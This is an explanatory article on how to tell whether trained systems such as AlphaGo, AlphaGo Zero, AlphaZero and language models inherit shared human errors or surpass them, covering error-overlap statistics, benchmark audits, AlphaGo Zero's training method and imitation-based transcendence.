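# How to tell whether a learned policy inherited human blind spots or escaped them

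## Shared human errors, and what it means to inherit or escape them

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of what people have done, such as games between strong players, text from books and websites, and answers written by experts. Such a system may repeat mistakes that nearly everyone makes, but it may also find better choices than any person would. The two are hard to tell apart because a person who makes the same mistake sees nothing wrong with it, and an improvement on human practice often looks like a blunder at first.

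The board game Go, in which two players place stones on a grid and compete for territory, has a well-documented example of a shared human blind spot. Players had long dismissed invading an opponent's corner at the "3-3 point", three lines in from each edge, during the opening, because the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo, a Go program built by the company DeepMind, played the move anyway, and Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, judged the idea sound on closer study. In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), the professional Michael Redmond counted early 3-3 invasions in only 2 of the 60 games of AlphaGo's "Master" series, but even those shocked his colleagues. He then counted about 40 such invasions in 50 games that the program played against itself. A writer for the American Go Association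 remarked that a year earlier any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried this. By the time of that remark, Ke Jie, whom many considered the best player in the world, was playing the move himself.

AlphaGo's version of the invasion left out some of the textbook exchanges, so the corner stayed unsettled and the opponent gained less. Professionals may therefore have been right about the textbook sequence but wrong to judge the invasion by that one continuation. However, AlphaGo first learned from human games, and Baker and Hui note that it usually plays the standard human corner sequences. Its moves alone don't show whether those sequences are good or whether some are mistakes that it learned from people and never unlearned.

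### The vocabulary

A trained system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, move or answer in each situation. A shared human error, or blind spot, is a mistake that most competent people make on the same question, so asking more people does not expose it.

A larger crowd does not correct an error that most of its members share. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports that most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania said yes. The capital is Harrisburg, and a larger crowd would only have given the wrong answer more firmly. The paper's study of art prices shows that a panel can also do worse than its members. Faced with a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the right price range, while the majority of the panel got even the direction right only 10% of the time. Each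 professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once per voter.

Confidence is no better as a warning of shared errors. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) reviews experiments in which confidence followed the popularity of an answer. On questions where the popular answer was wrong, more confident people were less likely to be right. The paper attributes this to people of similar background drawing on the same pool of cues. Prelec and colleagues partly remedy the problem by asking people to predict how others will vote, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions, this cut errors by 21.3% compared with a majority vote. But the method depends on a minority who hold the missing evidence, and Go probably had no such minority before AlphaGo.

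An inherited error is a shared human error that a system makes because it learned from human data or judgements. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that cause. A learner's own error comes from the training method or the network, and competent people do not make it.

Human-data initialization means first training a system to imitate human examples, then improving it by other means. Tabula rasa training starts from random play or random guesses, with the rules and a score but no human examples. In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes DeepMind's use of both starting points. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from self-play, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. An outcome reward is a training signal based on a result, such as a win, a checked proof or a measured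 binding strength, rather than on a person's opinion.

An answer key, also called ground truth, is a source of correct answers that does not depend on human judgement. The final score of a Go game qualifies, but a list of answers that experts agreed on does not, however careful the experts were. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports an extreme case from a satellite catalogue, where two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of constants. The checks could never disagree on any entry in that table, so their agreement there carried no information. Testing a model against human opinion has a milder form of the same problem if the model also learned from human opinion.

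### Four results on one question

When a person and a model answer a question that has a correct answer, there are four possible results: both are right, only the human is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. A tester can sort questions into these four groups with a true answer key, but not with human answers alone.

| Result | Model's mark against a true answer key | Model's mark against the human answer |
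|---|---|---|
| Both right | Right | Right |
| Only the human wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Only the model wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Both wrong, same answer | Wrong | Right |
| Both wrong, different answers | Wrong | Wrong |

Grading against human answers therefore counts a model's best results as failures and its inherited errors as successes. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators took AlphaGo's "Move 37", from its 2016 match with the champion Lee Sae Dol, for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Where items have set solutions, the "only the human wrong" group can be large. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built on Dutch word puzzles, all three human judgments missed 43 items, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of them. A manual check of those items found no single cause.

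Recent audits suggest how much faulty marking distorts scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review, although the number of questions also fell from 202 to 116 as reviewers removed flawed ones. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 audited failures to the question, the reference answer or the grading, and four to the model. Much of this was software failing to recognise a correct formula in an equivalent form, rather than human error about physics. But on UGPhysics, an undergraduate set, 18 of the 22 audited failures came from the question or the reference answer. Vision research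 has a similar problem. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 42% and 48% of the five most accurate models' apparent errors were on images that the audit flagged as mislabeled.

These audits mostly check answers that disagree with the reference answer. On four of the six physics benchmarks, reviewers examined only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model matched. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, warns that a faulty answer key can reward a model for reproducing its errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found an apparent example of this. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with labels the audit had identified as wrong 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Most likely, the benchmark had leaked into its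 training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to that benchmark.

### Measuring error overlap

Error overlap is how much more often two judges fail on the same items than you would expect from their separate error rates. The comparison is needed because two judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. They applied it to right/wrong results:

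kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates, which is how often independent judges with the same accuracies would agree. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

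Suppose there are 1,000 items, of which humans get 200 wrong and a model gets 100 wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If both are wrong on 80 of the same items, both are right on 780, so observed agreement is 0.86 and kappa is 0.12 / 0.26, or 0.46. If both are wrong on only 20 of the same items, both are right on 720, so observed agreement is 0.74 and kappa is 0.

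In this example, using human answers as the key would also favor the model that shares more human errors. With yes/no questions, a model's score against those answers is its observed agreement with humans. The model that shares 80 human errors therefore scores 86% and the one that shares 20 scores 74%, although both answer exactly 900 items correctly.

Kappa cannot reach 1 when the model and the humans have different error rates. Even if all 100 of the model's errors fell among the humans' 200, kappa would be only 0.62. A middling kappa can therefore occur even when the humans also made nearly all of the model's errors.

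Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image-recognition networks pictures in which an object's shape conflicted with its surface texture. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of only 0.068 with people but 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network of different design meant to resemble the brain's visual system. These networks had all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labeled by people, but their mistakes looked little like human ones. Training on human labels therefore does not guarantee human errors, at least on pictures this unusual.

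Right/wrong results also throw away information. If a person answers B and a model answers C, and the truth is A, kappa counts the pair as agreeing. For inheritance that is backwards, since a copied mistake should be the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, who used their measure to show among other things that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, proposed a refinement called CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". It keeps the form of kappa and changes what goes in. For multiple-choice questions:

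CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = (1/N) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

c_exp = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) · (1/N) Σₓ 1/(kₓ − 1)

Here N is the number of questions, x runs over the questions, and o runs over the options of each question. p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two judges give to option o, so c_obs is how often they would pick the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities. a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that each judge gives to the correct option, and kₓ is the number of options for question x. The last factor spreads chance errors evenly over the wrong options. If a judge reports only a choice, that option gets probability 1 and the others get 0. When both judges report only choices and each question has two options, CAPA reduces to the kappa of Geirhos and colleagues.

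If the 1,000 items have four options each, and the human and the model are both wrong on 80 of them as before, expected agreement is about 0.727. CAPA is then 0.49 if they choose the same wrong option on all 80 items, and 0.20 if they never do. It stays above zero because they are still both right more often than expected by chance, so even CAPA mixes shared competence with shared mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a cruder measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) made a similar comparison between models and students, using 3,202 four-option questions and records of students' answers. When a language model erred, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between about 49% and 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected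 from random choice among the three wrong options. This overlap is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because good test writers design wrong options to catch predictable mistakes, and such options may catch any learner with an incomplete grasp of the subject.

### Hard questions and the missing control

Some questions are hard for everyone, so humans and a model can share errors even if neither learned from the other. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 items are hard. Humans fail on 60% of the hard items and 10% of the rest, which makes 200 errors. The model fails on 40% of the hard items and 2.5% of the rest, which makes 100. If their errors are independent within each group, they will still both fail on about 50 items (48 hard, 2 easy), compared with the 20 that their overall error rates predict. Kappa is then 0.23, half the value in the earlier example.

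Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* summarises the theory of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller, in which versions fail together on inputs that are hard for everyone, even when people wrote them separately. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson in 1986 had 27 programmers at two universities each write a missile-launch decision program without contact with one another. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

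Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They ran 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The main cause was a geometric error. The task called for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. A follow-up study of the human programs from 1986 had also traced most joint failures to a few faults, chiefly in geometric computations. The agents may have learned the error from human code, or the geometry may simply be easy to get wrong. The data fit both explanations, and Ron and colleagues list shared training text among the factors they could not separate.

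Much of the evidence on language models doesn't show whether shared errors come from the training text or from the test items themselves. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that different models err on the same items in the same direction. It lists similar training text, properties of the items, and errors in the answer key as possible causes. Removing suspect answers barely changed the result, which largely rules out the answer key but not the other two. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gets a little further by comparing prompts that pose nearly the same everyday problem in different words. People and 46 language models tended to make errors on the same wordings. Because the problem stayed nearly the same, its logical difficulty explains less of this overlap, but some wordings may still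 be harder for any reader.

*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that every network it tested classified 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and that every one failed on another 11.5%. Differences between networks became clear only after removing both groups. Discarding the items that all people and models get right, or all get wrong, would likewise sharpen a comparison between them, but it would not explain why their remaining errors coincide.

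A system that never saw human data can help explain why a learned policy shares a human mistake. If that system makes the mistake too, the question is probably hard for learners in general. If it avoids the mistake and a human-trained system does not, the human data is the suspected cause. The cleanest test compares two training runs of one system that differ only in whether the developers used human data, with the same network, computing budget, reward and test questions. Suppose each run errs on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the run with human data shares 80 of its errors with people while the run without shares 50. Difficulty then accounts for 50 shared errors, and the extra 30 are the best available estimate of what the system inherited. Two runs also differ by chance, so a careful test repeats each one several times from different random starting points.

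Pairs of training runs that differ only in whether they use human data are rare, partly because they double the cost of training and one of the two runs may produce a system nobody wants to use. Comparing existing systems is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret because the systems may differ in other ways, as AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero did. The larger obstacle is that training without human data requires a score that a machine can compute without people. Games and formal proof have such a score, but ordinary language does not, and a language model trained without human text would have no language in which to answer. Even with a successful pair, the tester would need a correct answer key to tell which run had erred.

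With so few clean comparisons, opinion is split on what human data does to a learner. The first view is that human data limits what a system can learn, because imitation keeps it close to human habits and later training never searches far enough from them. The second is that systems can outgrow their human data, which gives them a useful start but leaves little lasting trace once they train on results. The third is that every training method leaves its own blind spots, so a system trained without human data avoids human errors but makes others that no person would make.

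## The case that human data limits what a system can learn

The best-known advocates of this view are David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can bring a system to a competent human level in many fields but doubt that it can go much further. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have nearly used up the human data that could still improve a strong system, and existing data can't include theorems that nobody has found yet.

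The argument is stronger when it concerns mistakes than when it concerns a shortage of data, which would slow a learner down without misleading it. Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A system trained this way gets no reward for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, and Silver and Sutton say this usually results in an "impenetrable ceiling". They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A grounded reward is close to an outcome reward, but it can still involve people. For example, someone can supply one by eating a cake and reporting that it tastes good. An expert who only approves the recipe is predicting how the cake will taste, so that approval is not a grounded reward.

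"Welcome to the Era of Experience" warns that a system can inherit faulty ways of reasoning from human data. A machine trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. Nothing in either body of text would have exposed the error, because the writers shared it. People needed experiments to get past each way of thinking. That history supports the need for experiments, but it doesn't show that a learner should avoid human teaching, since the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied him first.

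Silver and Sutton claim that experience must come to outweigh human data, but they don't require systems to do without human data. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a language that software can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. Concluding that human data leaves a lasting limit requires the further claim that a system that begins by imitating people will keep searching close to human habits even after its reward comes from results.

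Both men have founded companies based on their position. Silver's London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. In June it still had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. A podcast page, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, gives their goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and hold that a system must keep correcting its approximations because the world is so much more complex than any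 agent or simulator. These are research plans, and the most detailed evidence for the view comes from a much older program, AlphaGo Zero.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

DeepMind published its account of the program in 2017. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network f with adjustable parameters θ. The input s is the board: where both players' stones are now, where they were over the previous seven turns, and whose turn it is. The network computes two outputs:

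(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v predicts the result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The parameters start at random values, so at first neither output is useful.

Before each move in training, the program looks ahead with a tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the moves explored so far, choosing at every step the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

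U(s,a) = c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, P(s,a) is the probability the network assigned to it, and c_puct is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. U is therefore a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path that led there.

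When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of move probabilities, π, with higher probabilities for moves visited more often. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits to keep the games varied. After that, it plays the most-visited move. Because the search looks ahead, π usually favors much stronger moves than p does. Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes in one policy and returns a stronger one.

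When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position, z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to match its initial move probabilities to those the search returns. The last term penalises large parameters to keep the network from fitting its training games too closely. For example, if there are only two legal moves, the network might give them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the search finds that the first is weaker than it looked and returns 0.3 and 0.7. The middle term is then 1.19, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the search. If v was 0.4 and the player won (z = 1), (z − v)² adds 0.36.

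The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better training targets. A new version is used to generate self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best version. In the shorter of two training runs, the program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

DeepMind also used this loss to train an imitator for comparison, setting π to 1 for the move that a human player had made and giving the forecast of the winner much less weight. A network that minimised the middle term perfectly would give each move the probability with which people choose it. By always playing its most probable move, such a network could avoid the slips of individual players and so beat its average teacher, but it would still make any mistake that was the most common human choice. In self-play, human moves do not fix the target, because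 π changes as the search improves.

The formula for U also suggests how training on human games first could keep limiting a system after imitation ends. If human players almost never choose a move, a network trained on their games gives it a tiny P, and the search may never look at it. Suppose c_puct is 1, a conventional move has P = 0.5 and an average value of 0.1, and an untried alternative starts at Q = 0. If the alternative has P = 0.1, the search tries it after eight visits to the conventional move. If it has P = 0.001, the search tries it only after about 11,000 visits, far more than the 1,600 simulations available.

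DeepMind's training includes a partial remedy. In self-play, random noise makes up a quarter of the network's probabilities for the move about to be played, so even unlikely moves are sometimes tried. But no noise is added at positions deeper in the search, and the search may still reject a good move if the network misjudges the positions that follow it. Human habits could therefore plausibly persist, but only a comparison of trained systems could show how much they do.

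### Comparisons with programs that learned from people

DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate amateur games from the KGS Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted moves with 54.3% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network of the same size. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play. They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but a table in the same paper shows it doing worse, with an error of 0.207 against AlphaGo Zero's 0.177.

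A network that had never seen a human move still ranked the professional's choice first in 49.0% of positions. Much of a human-trained program's agreement with people would therefore probably have arisen without human data, so that agreement is weak evidence of inheritance.

The comparison does not fully test the wider claim, because the human-trained network only imitated amateurs and never went on to self-play. Its defeat shows that self-play beat the imitation of amateurs, but it does not show that a system that starts from human data stays limited.

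The matches against earlier versions of AlphaGo are a closer test, because those versions learned from human games and then from self-play. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. A second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep and 40 days of training, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. DeepMind also ran a tournament with five seconds per move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

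| Program | Start of training | Network | Handcrafted inputs and rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Separate policy and value networks, older design | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Combined network, same design as AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | Combined network, newer design | No | 5,185 |

Handcrafted inputs are features of the position that programmers thought worth pointing out to the network. Rollouts are fast games that a program plays to the end to estimate who is ahead.

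Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is poor evidence for that, because AlphaGo Lee also had a weaker network. In a separate experiment, DeepMind trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older layers with residual ones (a design that makes very deep networks easier to train) added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points in the final tournament. Ratings from different experiments aren't exactly comparable, but the network change alone could account for most of that lead.

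AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. It also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs and rollouts. Its rating was 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee's, which is about 77% of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Silver and Hassabis give the main credit to the new algorithm, which AlphaGo Master also used.

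That leaves AlphaGo Zero with a lead of 327 points, enough to win roughly 86% of games, which is consistent with the 89–11 match result. Starting from human data may explain some of AlphaGo Master's deficit, but so may its handcrafted inputs or rollouts. The paper gives neither the size of AlphaGo Master's network nor its training time, and differences in either could also explain the lead. The result fits the view that human data holds a system back, but it doesn't show how much of the lead, if any, is due to human data.

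None of the comparisons in the AlphaGo Zero paper isolates the effect of starting from human data. DeepMind had already trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human moves. It could have continued training that network through self-play under the same conditions as AlphaGo Zero, but the paper reports no such run. Ratings from that run would only partly show whether the network kept human blind spots, because two programs of equal strength can make different mistakes. A tester would also have to compare the two programs' moves in positions where people are known to go wrong.

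### What "tabula rasa" still builds in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that AlphaGo Zero was never a blank slate. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Gary Marcus describes a learning system in terms of its innate algorithms, its innate ways of representing things, its innate knowledge and its experience. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and almost no innate algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, however, had the rules of Go and the structure of the board from the start. Its programmers also supplied the tree search and used convolutional layers, which detect the same pattern wherever it occurs on the board. They exploited the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. Marcus notes that DeepMind's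 earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate, because it worked from screen pixels, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search. On this reading, AlphaGo Zero shows how much a designer gains by building in the right things.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had disclosed much of this. They list the rules, a scoring method, the grid and the symmetries as the knowledge their program uses, but leave out the tree search. The rules of Go define the game, and a rotated board is equivalent to the original, so neither the rules nor the symmetries can pass on a mistaken human belief about which moves are good. The choice of network and search could cause errors, but the program would not have inherited them from human players.

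The objection is stronger against extending the result beyond board games. Marcus argues that the same machinery may suffice only for games like Go and chess, in which two players see everything and chance plays no part. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because its simulator of Go was exact. A doctor or an economist has no such simulator, and Sutton's current premise at Oak Lab is that no simulator can match the real world. Silver and Sutton concede that the earlier game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended ones. They hope to do so by using measured quantities such as exam results, heart rates or the strength of a material as rewards.

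### Knowledge that people did not have

Even without a paired test, self-play can show what human records lack. AlphaGo's games left open whether the standard human corner sequences are good or merely inherited, and AlphaGo Zero's training provides a partial answer. Silver and colleagues identify five corner sequences, common in professional play, that AlphaGo Zero found without having seen a human game, which suggests that people had not settled on them by custom alone. But the program later moved on to variations that nobody had known. After 47 hours, it most often played a version of the 3-3 invasion that professionals also use, but it later came to prefer a new one.

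At 10 hours, the program's most frequent choice was a weak corner move, so frequency is an imperfect guide to quality. Its later choices are better evidence because the program was far stronger by then, but the paper does not test the individual sequences against each other.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things late that people learn early, such as ladders. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders among their first lessons, but the program learned them only much later in its training. Human games would have contained plenty of examples, so learning without them probably slowed the program down.

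Chess offers a more direct search for missing human knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess by self-play. They took positions on which two late versions of the program disagreed, so that the ideas involved would be ones it had learned near the end of training. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two:

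minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity along the chosen and the rejected lines. Making ‖v‖₁ small keeps the direction simple, since most of its entries are then zero. The inequality is reversed for plans meant to prevent something. Each direction that met the conditions counted as a candidate concept.

Most candidates turned out to be useless. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted the main directions of each set. The novelty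 score of a concept is

min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

where the uᵢʰ are directions from human games and the uᵢᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's. The coefficients β and γ are chosen to rebuild v as closely as possible from each set. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if the score stayed positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%.

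The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The paper gives their scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
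| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The totals work out at 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the gains were five, three, two and one puzzles. The study had no control group that practised without AlphaZero's explanations, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores show that the players got better at predicting the program, but not that its moves were the best ones. The main evidence for that is AlphaZero's overall strength.

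The players' comments make it less likely that they were just copying. In one position, a grandmaster immediately developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to move the bishop two squares further first, provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreat the bishop. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why provoking the pawn move mattered. Strong players already knew about provoking pawn moves, so the new part was using the idea to prepare a sacrifice that goes against ordinary principles. In their final answers, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it for something more familiar.

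Go has a much larger record of what happens when people meet such ideas. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. In each position, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human move was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the human's 52%, the human move scored 97.

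By KataGo's measure, the quality of professional Go play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the arrival of other strong programs. The flat stretch may matter more for the view that human data sets a limit, because professionals spent those decades studying one another's games, much as an imitating network would.

Go players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen earlier in their data. Before strong Go programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

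Players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, but several checks suggest that memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent. When the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the historical record, so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

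Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. Their measure also treats KataGo's judgments as correct, so a mistake that professionals picked up and KataGo shares would count as progress. A larger difficulty for the view that human data limits a learner is that new ideas came from systems that had started from human games. These include the AlphaGo that played Move 37 against Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Master, whose early 3-3 invasions shocked professionals.

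## The case that systems can outgrow their human data

People who hold the second view of human data expect a system that starts from human records, as AlphaGo did, to surpass the people who made those records. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such a system to a student who learns a teacher's methods and then applies them faster and with fewer mistakes.

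The essay also argues that imitation alone could be enough in principle. Its example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it predicted Mars's position, so training would reward it for learning laws that Brahe didn't know. The argument works because the entries depended on where Mars was, whatever Brahe believed about it. A model trained to predict Brahe's explanations would instead be rewarded for repeating his belief that the Sun circled the Earth. Most human data mixes the two kinds of record. The essay concedes in a note that language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so the example shows only what imitation could achieve.

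### Averaging out individual mistakes

A model trained to imitate experts can also outperform them by dropping the mistakes that each expert makes separately. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out conditions under which this happens and tested them in chess. They define transcendence as earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts whose data the model learned from.

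Suppose there are k experts, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that imitates them all perfectly learns their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model draws its answers from these probabilities, it cannot beat the best expert. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average is never higher than its largest member. That changes when the user lowers the sampling temperature T, a setting that sharpens the probabilities before the model draws an answer. In its usual form,

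f_T(y|x) = f̄(y|x)^(1/T) / Σ_y′ f̄(y′|x)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As T approaches 0, the model always gives its most probable answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts. For example, suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise plays blunder A and the other plays blunder B. Averaging them gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At T = 1 the model is no better than either player, but at T = 0.1 it plays the right move about 90% of the time.

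Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most probable answer. They give two cases where this happens. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of these areas. The proofs also assume that all the experts face the same range of questions and answer equally often, that every possible question can turn up in training, and that the model has unlimited data and can fit any function.

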